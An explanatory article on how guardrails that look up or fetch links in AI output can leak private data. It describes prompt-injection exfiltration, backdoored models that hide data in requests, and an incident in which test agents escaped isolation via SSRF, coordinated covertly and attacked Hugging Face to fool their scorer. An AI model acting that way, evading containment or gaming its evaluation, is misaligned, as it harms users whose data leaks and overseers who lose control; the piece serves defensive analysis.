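# Can AI output monitors that open or look up links leak data?

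## What happens when software checks a link

An output monitor is software that inspects an AI model's text or tool calls in order to flag or block them. A tool call is a model's request for another program to do something, such as search the web or send an email. Companies use output monitors with chatbots and AI agents to catch problems such as abusive text, private data and bad links. A guardrail is a monitor placed in an application's path, where it can stop messages going into or out of the model. Some guardrails check whether a link works by looking up its domain name or requesting its page. Because a web address can contain data, this check may send information to whoever runs the server that receives the request.

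Suppose a customer asks a parcel company's chatbot where order 48213 is, and the model writes an answer with a link to the tracking page. Before the customer sees the answer, a guardrail extracts the link and tests it. *URL Guardrail*, an add-on for the software company WSO2's gateway product, sends each link a short web request by default, though an operator can set it to look up only the domain name. If the check fails, it blocks the message. The guardrail has therefore sent data across the internet before the customer clicks anything, and depending on the kind of check, that data may include the order number. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes more generally that opening a link also sends its address to the site, and that websites commonly log these addresses.

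Here that does no harm, because the parcel company issued the number and runs the tracking site. It would matter if the address held something private and a stranger ran the site. How much the stranger would learn depends on how the address is laid out and what the check sends.

### The parts of an address

After the protocol, `https`, the tracking link reads `track.parcels.example/orders/48213?lang=en`. Everything before the first slash in that text is the host name, which identifies the server. It consists of labels separated by dots and is easiest to read from the right. The top-level domain is `.example`, which no real site uses; a real address might have `.com` instead. The company registered the domain `parcels.example`, and `track` is a subdomain, a label that the domain's owner can add without registering anything else. The path, `/orders/48213`, follows the host name. The query,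 `lang=en`, follows the question mark and here sets the language of the page.

*Uniform Resource Identifier (URI)* (Berners-Lee, 2005), the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard for addresses, describes both the path and the query as containing data used to identify a resource. The standard restricts which characters may appear, but the people who run the site decide what they mean. The parcel company could have put the order number in the query instead, or given every order its own subdomain, as in `48213.parcels.example`, provided that it set up its servers to match.

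### The DNS lookup

Machines on the internet reach one another by numeric address, and resolving a name means asking the Domain Name System (DNS) for the address that belongs to it. *DNS Privacy Considerations* (Wicinski, 2021) describes the steps. The guardrail's machine first sends the name to a recursive resolver, a server that handles lookups for many machines. The guardrail's organisation, an internet provider or a public service such as Google Public DNS may run the resolver. If the resolver has no stored answer, it queries a root name server, which refers it to the servers for the top-level domain. Those servers refer it to the name servers for `parcels.example`, which return the address. These last servers are authoritative, which the IETF's glossary of DNS terms defines as able to answer for the domain without querying any other server. The domain's owner runs them or has a hosting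 company do it.

Traditionally, the resolver sends the full name at each stage, so the operators of the root and top-level servers receive more than they need. Many resolvers now send each server only the relevant part of the name, a practice called query name minimization. This does little to limit what the domain's own name server receives, since that server generally needs the whole name to answer.

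Caching reduces the traffic further, because the resolver keeps each answer for a while and can answer a second query for `track.parcels.example` itself during that time. But a name that nobody has looked up before cannot be in the cache, so its first lookup normally goes all the way to the domain's name server. The operator of that server sees the name, but usually with the resolver's IP address rather than that of the guardrail's machine. Wicinski notes two exceptions: some people run a resolver on their own machine, and some resolvers pass on part of the client's address through a DNS extension.

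### Requests, redirects and images

Once it has the number, the checking program can fetch the link by sending a web request to the address. The IETF's *HTTP Semantics*, the standard for such requests, defines several methods. GET asks for the page. HEAD asks only for the headers, a few lines of information about the page such as its type and length. According to the IETF, software often uses HEAD to test links, since it does so without transferring the page. But a HEAD request contains the same path and query as a GET request, and most servers log every request regardless of its method.

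The standard classes both methods as "safe", meaning that the client is only asking to read and does not expect to change anything on the server. This is meant to let search-engine crawlers and similar programs follow links without causing harm. However, some sites put an action such as "delete" in the query, and a program that sends GET to every link it finds may carry out that action. The term "safe" also does not cover confidentiality. The IETF warns that "URIs are intended to be shared, not secured" and that it is unwise to put anything sensitive in them.

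HTTPS encrypts the request, so an eavesdropper along the way can't read the path and query. The site can still read the whole request because it has to decrypt it to answer. A fragment, the `#` at the end of an address and the text after it, usually marks a place on the page. It isn't sent with the request, but scripts on the page can read it once a browser has loaded them.

A site can also answer with a redirect, which gives the checking program another address to try. If the program follows it, it looks up the new host name, if that is different, and sends another request. The first site controls what the second address contains, so it can include the order number or leave it out. OpenAI points out that many legitimate websites support redirects. A checker that judges only the first domain can therefore end up at a site it would never have approved.

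A browser loading a page often sends much more than a single GET request. MDN's *Populating the page*, a guide for web developers, explains that a browser reads the page it receives and automatically requests the images, style sheets and scripts it finds there. Every new host name on the page needs its own DNS lookup. Similarly, if a model's answer in a browser-based chat window includes an image from another server, displaying the answer can fetch that image. According to Wicinski, merely reading a page may also trigger DNS lookups for links that nobody selects, because browsers resolve some names in advance to save time.

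### Seven ways of checking

The table takes the tracking link through seven checks, starting with the one that sends least.

| Check | What leaves the guardrail's machine | Who outside can learn the order number |
|---|---|---|
| Read the string | Nothing | Nobody |
| Compare with a local list | Nothing about this link | Nobody |
| Ask a reputation service | The full address, or a few bytes computed from it | The service's operator, if it receives the full address |
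| Resolve the domain | `track.parcels.example` | Nobody, as the number is in the path |
| Send HEAD | The host name for the lookup, then the path and query | The site's operator |
| Send GET | The same as for HEAD | The site's operator |
| Render the page | The same as for GET, plus requests for whatever the page loads | The site's operator, and anyone to whom the page passes the number |

Reading the string can catch a malformed address, a domain that imitates a well-known brand, or text in the path that looks like a password. The tracking link would pass this check if a simple rule accepted the company's own domain. A local list is a stored file of known good or bad addresses. Its supplier can see that somebody downloaded it, but not which links the guardrail later compares with it. These lists go out of date. Google, whose Safe Browsing service provides them to browsers and other software,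 reports that local threat lists have become less effective as threats have grown in number and speed.

That is one reason to ask a reputation service, which keeps an up-to-date record of dangerous addresses. Google offers two methods. In the simpler one, the program sends the raw address, including the order number, and Google lists the lack of confidentiality as a drawback. In the other, the program computes a hash of the address (a fixed-length value that cannot be reversed to recover the address) and sends only the first four bytes. Google returns the full hashes of any known threats that begin with those bytes, and the program looks for a match on its own machine. Four bytes allow about 4.3 billion values, so many possible addresses share each one. The four bytes alone therefore do not reveal the order number, though someone with a short list of candidate addresses could test each address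 against them.

Google's *Real Time Mode* reduces the traffic further. The program keeps a downloaded list of sites that are probably harmless, and if it finds the site there, it consults only its local threat lists. Otherwise it does the remote hash check. Google also offers an optional relay, run by another company, that forwards requests in encrypted form. The relay's operator sees the IP address but can't read the content, which Google receives without the IP address.

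A reputation service may well receive private data, but the link's author did not choose the service and normally cannot see its logs. Resolving the domain is the first check that reaches a server the author chose. "Contact" here means any resolving or fetching that such a server can observe. For the tracking link, the operator of the company's name server sees at most that somebody looked up `track.parcels.example`. The operator does not see the number 48213, because a DNS query includes the host name but not the path. If the company had used the form `48213.parcels.example`, the lookup alone could have delivered the number to the operators of both the resolver and the name server. The lookup confirms only that the name exists.

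A HEAD request lets the guardrail check whether the page exists, but it also sends the order number to the site, whichever form of address the company uses. The site's operator also sees the IP address the request came from, and often the name of the program that sent it. If the guardrail then blocks the message, the customer doesn't get the link, but the site has already received all of this information. A GET request reveals no more of the address than HEAD does, and it lets the guardrail read the page, for instance to look for signs of a fake login form.

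Rendering the page, which means opening it in a real browser, is the most thorough check, but it also spreads information the furthest. If the tracking page loads a map from one company and visitor statistics from another, both companies receive requests from the guardrail's browser. Whether they also receive the order number depends on how the page works. Its scripts can read the full address, including the fragment, and copy any part of it into further requests.

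### Prompt injection

In the parcel example, the model put the order number in the link because the tracking site needs it. A model may also put something in a link because an outsider told it to. An outsider can do this through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the model reads so that the model follows them. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes it as a form of social engineering in which a third party misleads the model.

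*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives an example from recruitment. An employer uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate uses hidden text in a CV to tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The employer supplied the CV as data, but the model follows the hidden text as an instruction. The NCSC calls this *indirect* prompt injection because the candidate has no direct access to the AI system and only writes something the system later processes.

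OpenAI describes an attack in which text planted in a web page tries to get a model to request an address containing private information, such as the user's email address or the title of a document. If the model complies, the attacker can read that information in the server's log. The user may notice nothing, because the request can happen in the background while an image loads or an application fetches a preview of the link. OpenAI focuses on addresses that its own agents load, and it lets them load an address automatically only if an independent crawler has already seen the same address in public. But a guardrail that opens links to check them sends the same kind of request, and it can do so on behalf of a model that has no web access.

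## When a link check becomes a way out for data

Suppose the parcel company's chatbot also answers complaints and can read customers' records. Somebody sends a complaint containing planted instructions. The model follows them and writes a reply with a link to a stranger's server, putting another customer's home address in the link's path. The chatbot has no web access, and the guardrail may well block the reply. But if the guardrail fetches the link before deciding, its request delivers the home address to the stranger's server log, even if the reply is then blocked.

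The guardrail has then provided an exfiltration channel, a path by which protected information reaches someone not allowed to have it. A deliberate leak has a sender, a signal and a receiver. The sender is whoever shapes the address to carry information, here the model following an outsider's instructions. The signal is the contact, which carries information through the name or address it delivers and the time it arrives. The receiver is whoever observes the contact, here the stranger who runs the server. The guardrail only carries the signal, and it may be working exactly as its makers intended.

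The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines exfiltration as the "unauthorized transfer of information from a system". OpenSSF's *Exfiltration* (2025), an entry in an open-source security glossary, adopts this wording. By this definition, the earlier test of the tracking link was not exfiltration, because it sent the order number only to the company that had issued it and so was not an unauthorized transfer.

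### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists were working on leaks of this kind before the web existed. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a program, the customer, that gives private data to another program, the service. Access rules can keep the service away from everything else, but it has to read its input, and it may pass that input to its owner. Lampson called the task of preventing this the confinement problem. Bad output shows that a service has done its job badly, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

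Lampson listed ways a service could leak data. It could write to a file that its owner reads later, or send its owner a message. It could also vary how heavily it uses the computer, so that another program can detect the change in speed. It could even hide information in the bill, because its owner has to receive a copy. Lampson estimated that a strict format for bills would cut this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that cutting it to zero would take much more.

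A link check can leak data in the same way as the bill. The guardrail has a legitimate reason to send out an address, and the model can hide data in that address.

The obvious remedy is to forbid the confined program to call any other program, but Lampson dismissed this as impractical. A less drastic rule allows a call if the other program is also confined or is trusted, meaning the customer believes it will neither leak data itself nor help a confined program leak data. Most companies trust their guardrail not to steal data. But a guardrail that contacts whatever address the model writes can help the model leak it, so a model whose output triggers such a guardrail is not confined, however tightly the company has locked down the machine the model runs on.

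Lampson also proposed that the caller, not the confined program, should determine everything that goes into a channel such as the bill. For link checks, this means the company would decide which addresses the guardrail contacts, with no influence from the model. Where enforcement takes too many resources, Lampson's alternative is to accept some leakage and limit the amount.

### Covert channels and side channels

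Two older terms for leaks by unexpected routes, *covert channel* and *side channel*, overlap with this one. NIST's glossary defines a covert channel as an unintended or unauthorized channel within a system that lets "two cooperating entities" pass information against the system's security policy. *This Is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (Randal, 2023), a survey of attacks on processors, separates the two terms by who takes part. In a covert-channel attack, a malicious sender deliberately leaks information to a malicious receiver, whereas the sender in a side-channel attack is a victim. Randal's early example of a side-channel attack dates from 1956, when British intelligence bugged a telephone next to a cipher machine in the Egyptian Embassy in London. The clicks the machine made as the clerk set it each morning revealed enough to break the cipher.

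A link check can leak data as a covert channel or a side channel. If someone has trained a model to leak data and the model writes an address for that person's server, the model and the server cooperate, as in a covert channel. The leak is a side channel if nobody has tampered with anything but the operator of a DNS resolver works out what the chatbot's users are asking about from the guardrail's ordinary lookups. Planted instructions fall between the two, because the model writes the address to carry data out, but only because an outsider has misled it, and the company that runs the model is a victim.

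*Time Protection* (2018), a paper on operating systems, describes a covert channel as the worst case for bandwidth because the two ends collude. An eavesdropper on a side channel gets only what the victim happens to leak. A model following planted instructions writes the address its attacker asked for, so in terms of how much data it can leak, it belongs with covert channels.

Usage has also shifted since 1973. Lampson reserved "covert channel" for things never meant to carry information, such as the load on the system, and put the bill in a separate class of legitimate channels. Millen recounts in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* how later researchers reclassified legitimate channels as information hiding, in which two parties may discuss only certain subjects and one slips something extra into the permitted content. That does not quite describe a link check either, because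 a model without web access has no permission to talk to the stranger about anything. "Exfiltration channel" is the more useful term here because it depends on who receives the information, not on what the designers intended. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) also treat exfiltration separately from side channels in *Beyond Data Privacy*, a survey of privacy risks in systems built on language models. The survey's side-channel category includes attacks that reconstruct a chat from the size and timing of encrypted packets.

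### The argument in six premises

The case for worrying about link checks rests on six premises:

1. The sender can shape the address.
2. The address can depend on a secret.
3. The monitor contacts the address without a person deciding that it should.
4. An outsider can observe the contact.
5. The contact happens even when the verdict is "block".
6. The monitor can reach places that the model cannot.

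Premises 1 to 4 are enough for data to leak. Premise 5 means blocking the message does not stop the leak, and premise 6 means the monitor gave the model a new route. All six can be disputed, and one or more of them is false for some products.

**Shaping the address.** A model that writes free text can write any address, but an application can prevent this. The parcel company could have the model insert a placeholder, which ordinary software then replaces with the correct tracking link. Someone who influenced the model would then have no control over the address. This defense works when the useful links come from a known set, but not for research assistants and other tools that cite pages nobody listed in advance. Those tools also have the most reason to test links, since models sometimes invent addresses.

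A chatbot that sees only public timetables and the user's question can leak little, though the question itself may be private. A company can also search each address for sensitive data before the guardrail contacts it. Data-loss prevention products do this for network traffic, looking for credit card numbers or excerpts from confidential documents. Borders and Prakash, in *Towards Quantification of Network-Based Information Leaks via HTTP*, argue that these products stop accidental and plain-text leaks but are fundamentally unable to detect encrypted ones. A filter on addresses has the same weakness. It can also miss a secret that doesn't appear in the address. If a model picks one of two harmless links according to whether a customer has missed a payment, the choice alone reveals whether they missed it.

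**No person approves each link.** OpenAI's Safe Url safeguard tries to detect when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party. OpenAI then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. A user who sees a stranger's home address in a link has a fair chance of stopping it. But a guardrail checks messages in bulk, usually before anybody has read them, and asking about every link would make it useless. OpenAI also worries that frequent warnings train people to click through them. And if the guardrail fetches a link to decide whether the user should see it, a confirmation box that appears afterwards is too late to stop a leak.

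Link previews have already caused this problem in messaging. To make a preview, a service such as Slack or Telegram automatically fetches a posted link and shows its title and image. The security company PromptArmor points out that this fetch makes the same type of network request as a click, so data can leave as soon as an AI agent posts its answer. The agent that leaked data in the *Silent Egress* (2026) experiment also previewed addresses automatically.

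Anyone who designs a link to carry data will normally point it at a server they can watch. A company can avoid contacting that server by consulting a stored copy of the web, or by sending a reputation service a few bytes of a hash, but this replaces the contact with another kind of check. Hiding where the contact comes from helps much less. The receiver may see only the IP address of a shared resolver or relay, but if the request contains someone's home address, they can read it without knowing which machine sent it.

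According to Borders and Prakash, restricting contact to reputable sites doesn't prevent every leak either, because an attacker can use any site that accepts input and shows it to other visitors, such as Wikipedia. Fewer sites would work for link checks than for web traffic in general, because sites normally take content for publication through POST, the web's method for sending data to a server, whereas link checks use HEAD or GET. The attacker would therefore need a reputable site that reveals something about the requests it receives, or one that redirects to a less reputable site.

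A guardrail can block a link and still leak the data in it. A sensible guardrail runs its quickest checks first, and it can reject a malformed address or a domain on its local blocklist without sending anything, which prevents the leak. But these checks are unlikely to catch a domain that an attacker registered last week. When they can't settle whether a link is safe, the guardrail needs the server's response before it can decide, as WSO2's does by default, and by then it has already sent the data in the link.

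**Reaching further than the model.** This premise matters most because it determines how much risk the monitor adds. Many models now browse the web. If a model can send requests to any address, an attacker can use that ability directly and gains little from a monitor that can also send them. On this view, companies should secure the model's own web access and treat link checks as a minor risk.

A guardrail that opens links seems to add little risk of a leak when the model it checks already has open internet access. But companies that handle sensitive data often limit a model with egress controls, which are rules on which outside systems a program may reach. The strictest version is an allowlist, which permits only listed addresses or domains. If the guardrail runs on another machine under looser rules, it adds more risk the tighter the model's rules are. A model can also be online and still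 have less reach than its guardrail. For example, OpenAI's agents automatically load only publicly known addresses. If a company had a guardrail open every link in such an agent's answers, the guardrail would also contact addresses that the agent could not.

Attackers and AI agents have already used routes like this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that OpenAI had cut off from the internet during training and testing. They could still install software from an internal package server, which had internet access to download packages. The agents exploited a flaw to make the server send requests to arbitrary destinations. This is server-side request forgery (SSRF), which means getting a server to make a request that the person or program prompting it could not make or should not cause. The package server was not a monitor, but it is the closest public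 parallel to the sixth premise. In one respect a link-checking guardrail would be easier to use, because it contacts outside addresses as part of its normal work, without anyone having to exploit a flaw first.

In *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, PromptArmor found that planted instructions could make Rovo, an agent that works across Atlassian's business software, send support tickets and internal documents to an attacker without any click by the user. An organisation's controls on web search did not prevent this, so an administrator who has switched off one web feature can't assume that the model is offline.

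### How much one contact can carry

Lampson's cheaper alternative, limiting the amount of leakage, requires a way to measure it. For a link check the calculation is simple if the model can only choose from a fixed list of k addresses. The receiver knows the list and sees which address the guardrail contacts. Information theory measures such a choice in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and each contact carries at most

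log₂(k) bits.

A choice between two addresses carries at most 1 bit, and a choice among 1,024 carries at most 10 bits, because ten yes-or-no answers have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. The choice carries less if the receiver could have guessed it, for instance because the model nearly always picks the same link. The limits for separate contacts add together.

Borders and Prakash use the same formula for web browsing. A person who selects one of n links on a page gives away up to log₂(n) bits. The images and scripts that a browser loads automatically give away nothing directly. Searching traffic for secrets fails when they are encrypted, so Borders and Prakash instead measured the most data that the traffic could hide. In a half-hour session of reading a blog, the browser sent 108,565 bytes of requests. After they discounted everything that the pages and the web's rules already determined,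 351 bytes remained, or 1.8 bytes per request. Sessions on other sites left more, up to 73 bytes per request for web mail, largely because the researchers' method could not recognise links generated by scripts.

By the same reasoning, a link check is harmless if the guardrail tests the same addresses at the same times every day, whatever the model has written, because its requests then carry no information about the model's data.

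With k = 1 the formula gives zero, and the receiver learns only whether the contact happened and when. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) shows one way such an address could get into an answer. A chat template is a small file that arranges a conversation into the text a model reads. The researchers altered templates so that an innocent phrase in a user's question would make the model add a fixed outside address to its answer. The models included the visible address about 90% of the time on average when the template was altered and the phrase was present, and never otherwise. The experiment did not involve a link checker. If one had contacted the address, the server's operator would have learned that somebody had used an altered template with the phrase, but nothing else about the conversation.

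Whether the monitor contacts an address can still reveal important information. If the model includes the address only when a patient's test result is positive, and the receiver knows when to expect an answer, a single contact reveals the result. A low capacity does not guarantee a low risk, because some secrets are only one bit long.

The table shows how the limit grows. Its two secrets are a five-digit order number such as 48213, which has 100,000 possible values (about 16.6 bits), and a 512-bit encryption key. In the last row, the model can freely choose 100 characters of the address, each an upper-case letter, a lower-case letter or a digit.

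| What the model can choose | Most bits per contact | Fewest contacts for the order number | Fewest contacts for the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 fixed address | 0 | Not possible by choice alone | Not possible by choice alone |
| 2 fixed addresses | 1 | 17 | 512 |
| 1,024 fixed addresses | 10 | 2 | 52 |
| 1,048,576 fixed addresses | 20 | 1 | 26 |
| 100 free characters | About 595 | 1 | 1 |

The Orange Book, the US government's old standard for secure computers, suggested treating 100 bits per second as a high rate for a leak. Millen questioned this by pointing out that even at one bit per second, a 512-bit key would leak in under nine minutes.

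A fixed list therefore slows a leak a great deal but does not stop it. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, makes the same point about known public addresses. The list's protection depends on how many contacts an attacker can cause before somebody notices. The formula also leaves out timing. A sender that controls when the guardrail makes contact can convey information through the delay, which Borders and Prakash count as a further source of leakage that they did not measure.

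### Cases at the edge of the definition

The definition of exfiltration is hardest to apply when there is no attacker. A guardrail may send full URLs, some of which contain private data, to a reputation service. If the company has agreed to let the service process such data, the transfer is authorized and so isn't exfiltration, even if it would surprise customers.

The risk is different if the service then passes the addresses on. Antipov (2026), in *Защищали от фишинга, а создали новый риск утечки*, an article on a Russian security news site, reports on scanners that check links for phishing. The 2 million addresses that had become public included thousands of links that in effect worked as keys. This fits the definition of an exfiltration channel, since protected information reached people with no right to it, although nobody had designed the addresses to leak. The keys were meant for the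 links' intended users, just as the order number was meant for the tracking site. Du and colleagues make the general point that exfiltration from AI systems can happen without an active attacker. As with a side channel, the sender is unwitting. Defences against planted text would not have stopped this leak, but keeping the scanner's results private would have.

A user might also supply the address, for example by pasting a private link to a shared document into a chat and asking for a summary. If the guardrail fetches the link, the document's host sees the path but learns nothing new from it, because the host issued the link. The host does learn that somebody opened the document, and when. Whether that counts as exfiltration depends on whether the user wanted to keep the visit from the host.

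Finally, a guardrail may approve a malicious link, and the customer may then click on it. The click would have sent the stranger the data anyway, so the check only made the leak happen earlier. It still did some harm, because the customer could no longer prevent the leak by looking at the link and deciding not to click.

### Three possible senders

Planted instructions are by far the best documented source of such leaks. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, defines exfiltration attacks as prompt injection against chatbots with access to private information, and has tagged 45 blog posts with the term. In a common form, the attacker gets the chatbot to display an image whose address contains the data. Embrace The Red reported such a leak to OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 and refers to dozens of similar vulnerabilities in AI products since then. Usually the user's browser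 or app makes the request to the image's address. A link-checking guardrail would make that request earlier, and even if the app never displayed the image or link.

An attack that relies on planted text works only if the text reaches the model and the model follows it. A filter on the model's input may catch the text, and the attacker may have to guess what private data the conversation contains.

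A model trained to leak avoids most of these. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) considers an attacker who takes an open model, trains it further and offers it for download as a specialist assistant, for example for people caring for a relative with dementia. The model behaves normally until a question contains certain words common in its field. It then looks up what it has stored about the user and sends this to the attacker's server in what looks like an ordinary document search. The server's reply can steer the conversation so that the user reveals more. The leak can begin without any planted text, so an input filter has nothing to detect, and every installed copy of the model has the same behaviour.

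The attack Zhang and Pei tested needs an agent that can both read stored user data and send requests to outside servers without restriction. They acknowledge that centrally hosted services with strict allowlists are less exposed. A guardrail that contacts every link in the model's answers could weaken that protection, because the model could put the data in a link and the guardrail would send it out. They did not test this, but it follows from the six premises. The sixth holds especially well here, since the allowlist blocks the model's requests to unlisted servers but may not apply to the guardrail's requests.

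A model might also leak data on its own initiative, without an outsider instructing it or anyone training it to do so. The most relevant evidence comes from the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents used the package server. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the incident from inside the company. Two staff members from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

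OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability and meant them to work in isolation. Some of their tasks were impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another on the package server, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. The summary by Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that they rarely seemed to want to deceive humans.

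The incident shows that capable models will sometimes use a communication route that nobody gave them, and will get a better-connected machine to make requests for them. A model would need to do both to leak data through a link checker of its own accord. However, the conditions were unusual because OpenAI ran the evaluation with fewer safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's normal set-up and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure on the same test by a factor of more than 100. It also estimates that its monitors of the models' written reasoning, which were not running on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. METR did not assess the safeguards, and its investigation focused on 7 to 13 July, so it did not cover the agents' earlier message boards or their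 later breach of OpenAI's own systems.

A model acting alone also has no ready receiver for the data, whereas someone who plants instructions or trains a model to leak has a server waiting. In July the agents could receive data from one another because they could all read the same package server. An ordinary chatbot has no obvious partner to check a log for it. The accounts by METR and OpenAI list no link-checking monitor among the routes the agents used, and as of December 2026 there appears to be no public report of any model using one on its own initiative to get data out.

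## Guardrails that contact the links they check

Four companies document guardrails that contact links in normal operation. LLM Guard, an open-source toolkit from the security company Protect AI, includes the URLReachability scanner. It finds the links in a model's answer and requests each one, according to Protect AI's *URL Reachability Scanner*. Guardrails AI's *Endpoint Is Reachable* describes a similar check that developers can install separately and add to their own applications. WSO2's URL Guardrail sends a HEAD request or, in its other mode, only looks up the domain. The URL analyzer from NeuralTrust, which sells security software for AI applications, downloads the linked page and searches the text for planted instructions and personal data.

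None of these checks runs until a developer or administrator adds it. The table gives what each one does after that.

| Guardrail | What it looks for | When it runs | Default behaviour | Documented limits on where it connects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard's URLReachability | Broken or invented links | After the model answers | Requests every link | None |
| Guardrails AI's EndpointIsReachable | Links that cannot be reached | After the model answers | Requests the link, and takes no action if the check fails | None |
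| WSO2's URL Guardrail | Broken or malicious links | Before the model, after it, or both | Sends HEAD to every link | Refuses some protocols |
| NeuralTrust's URL analyzer | Hidden instructions and personal data in the linked page | Before the model receives the message | Fetches every link | HTTPS only, no private addresses, optional domain lists |

This is good evidence of what the software does, but not that anyone has used it to get data out. It settles the third of the six premises for these products, because they contact addresses without a person deciding that they should. It is also relevant to the fifth premise, that the contact happens even when the verdict is "block". The application around the guardrail determines whether a sender can shape the address and whether the model has access to anything secret.

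### Checking that a link works

Models sometimes write links that look right but lead nowhere, and pages in a model's training data may have since disappeared. Protect AI built URLReachability to address both problems, saying that dead links make an answer less credible and less useful. The scanner accepts a link if the server replies with code 200, which means success. Developers can set it to accept other codes. Protect AI's sample configuration adds two more success codes and two redirect codes, and gives each server one second to reply.

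Guardrails AI demonstrates its link check on citations, using a model's output that gives a research paper's title and web address. The check passes when the address is correct. When the address has two extra digits at the end, the site returns a 404 code (page not found) and the check fails. A rule about the length of paper numbers would have caught that mistake without any request. Catching a number of the right length that belongs to no paper requires either contacting the site or having an up-to-date copy of its records. Even a successful request proves only that some page exists, so the check would have passed if the model had given a different paper's number.

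WSO2 marks the HEAD mode, which sends the link's path and query to the site, "Recommended for production use". It describes the lookup-only mode as faster but less reliable for finding broken links, and suggests it for restricted networks or where external calls should be minimized. WSO2's reasons are about reliability, and a company with private data in its chatbot might well choose differently.

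WSO2 also presents the guardrail as a security measure that blocks malicious links, but the test is weak for that purpose. A working fake bank site answers a HEAD request just as a real one does, so the guardrail would mostly stop malicious links whose sites had already gone offline. Links meant to collect data would also pass, because whoever collects the data needs a working server to receive it.

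Some of the guardrail's limits affect what it sends. WSO2 warns that the guardrail can pick up extra text along with a link, and it would presumably include that text in its request. WSO2 also suggests that operators consider retrying when a site is briefly down, which would send the same address again. Unless the operator selects a particular field, the guardrail searches the entire message for links. Chat applications usually send the earlier conversation to the model along with each new question, so a guardrail set to check only incoming requests may still contact links that the model wrote in its previous answers, possibly at every turn.

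### Finding instructions hidden in a page

NeuralTrust makes the fullest case for opening links. A user might ask an assistant to summarise a page that contains instructions meant for the assistant. A detector that reads only the prompt would miss them, because nobody in the conversation has typed anything suspicious. The address gives no clue either. NeuralTrust's *Content security* describes the danger as "a perfectly ordinary link to a page someone edited". A reputation service may correctly rate the site as safe, because only the edited page is dangerous.

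An allowlist has the same gap. NeuralTrust advises customers to approve a small number of domains and still scan their pages, in case somebody has compromised an approved site. A stored copy of a page could be out of date, so a program has to load the page to find planted text in the current version.

NeuralTrust gives two further reasons. A page may contain personal details, such as phone or credit card numbers, that should not reach the model, and companies in regulated industries may need a record of the outside material their AI systems processed. NeuralTrust lists the first reason under "data exfiltration", although it concerns data coming in with the page. The analyzer searches the page's text for personal data but does not check whether the URL carries data out. The company states that the URL itself "is not what is being judged".

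In the version for NeuralTrust's gateway product, TrustGate, the analyzer works in five steps:

1. It extracts the links from the request, including those in the prompt and in tool arguments, the details that a model supplies when it calls a tool.
2. It compares each domain with the operator's lists of allowed and blocked domains.
3. It fetches the remaining links in parallel.
4. It runs its detectors on the text that comes back.
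5. It logs the result, blocks the request or masks the personal data, depending on the operator's policy.

The fourth step scores how likely the page is to contain an attack, from 0 to 1. In NeuralTrust's example, a page scores 0.92, above the threshold of 0.70, so the gateway rejects the request.

This argument is strong when an agent is about to read the page. The agent would contact the site anyway, so the analyzer's fetch gives the site's operator little more than the agent's own request would. If the analyzer catches instructions planted on the page, it may also prevent them from causing a leak. When a user typed the link, its address contains nothing the model chose to include.

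The case is weaker for links that nobody intends the model to open. NeuralTrust's current analyzer fetches every unique link in the request, whatever the user asks for. For example, a user might paste in an email and ask for a reply. If the email contains links to the sender's website, a shared document and an unsubscribe page, the analyzer visits all three, even though the agent could write the reply without opening any of them.

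Tool arguments matter more for leaks because the model writes them. NeuralTrust's *Detector catalog* lists the analyzer for ordinary model traffic and for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. If a model asks a tool to open a page, the analyzer again only contacts the site before the tool does. But if the tool only saves a note or updates a customer's record, a link in the text would leave the company only because of the analyzer. NeuralTrust does not discuss this case, but it follows from the five steps if the stranger's domain is not on a blocklist and the operator has not set an allowlist.

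Other companies offer page scanning as a separate service. Enkrypt AI's *Guardrail Scan URL* describes a service that takes a link from an application and returns the page's title, its language and any passages that the detectors flagged. Enkrypt AI does not explain how the service obtains the page, but it almost certainly loads the page to get the title. The application controls which links it submits to this service, so the risk of a leak depends on whether it automatically submits links that the model wrote.

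### The verdict comes after the request

Like WSO2's guardrail, the other three normally need the server's reply to reach a verdict. In the complaint example, the stranger would have the home address whether URLReachability accepted the link, flagged it after an error or stopped waiting for a reply.

These guardrails treat the same reply differently. URLReachability flags a link that returns a 404 because it is designed to find dead pages. NeuralTrust's current analyzer lets the same link through because a missing page has no text that could mislead the model. The analyzer does report a page that takes too long to load, exceeds the size limit or isn't text, and it blocks the message if the operator has chosen to enforce the rule. Both approaches make sense for their purpose, but both tools have already sent the request by the time they assess the reply.

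Time and size limits do not help much with this. A timeout limits how long the guardrail waits, and a size limit restricts how much of the page it reads. NeuralTrust's gateway version also cancels its remaining fetches as soon as one page fails, which the company says minimises exposure. That may stop some requests, but the analyzer fetches links in parallel, so requests for the other pages may well have reached their servers by the time a detector has scored the first one.

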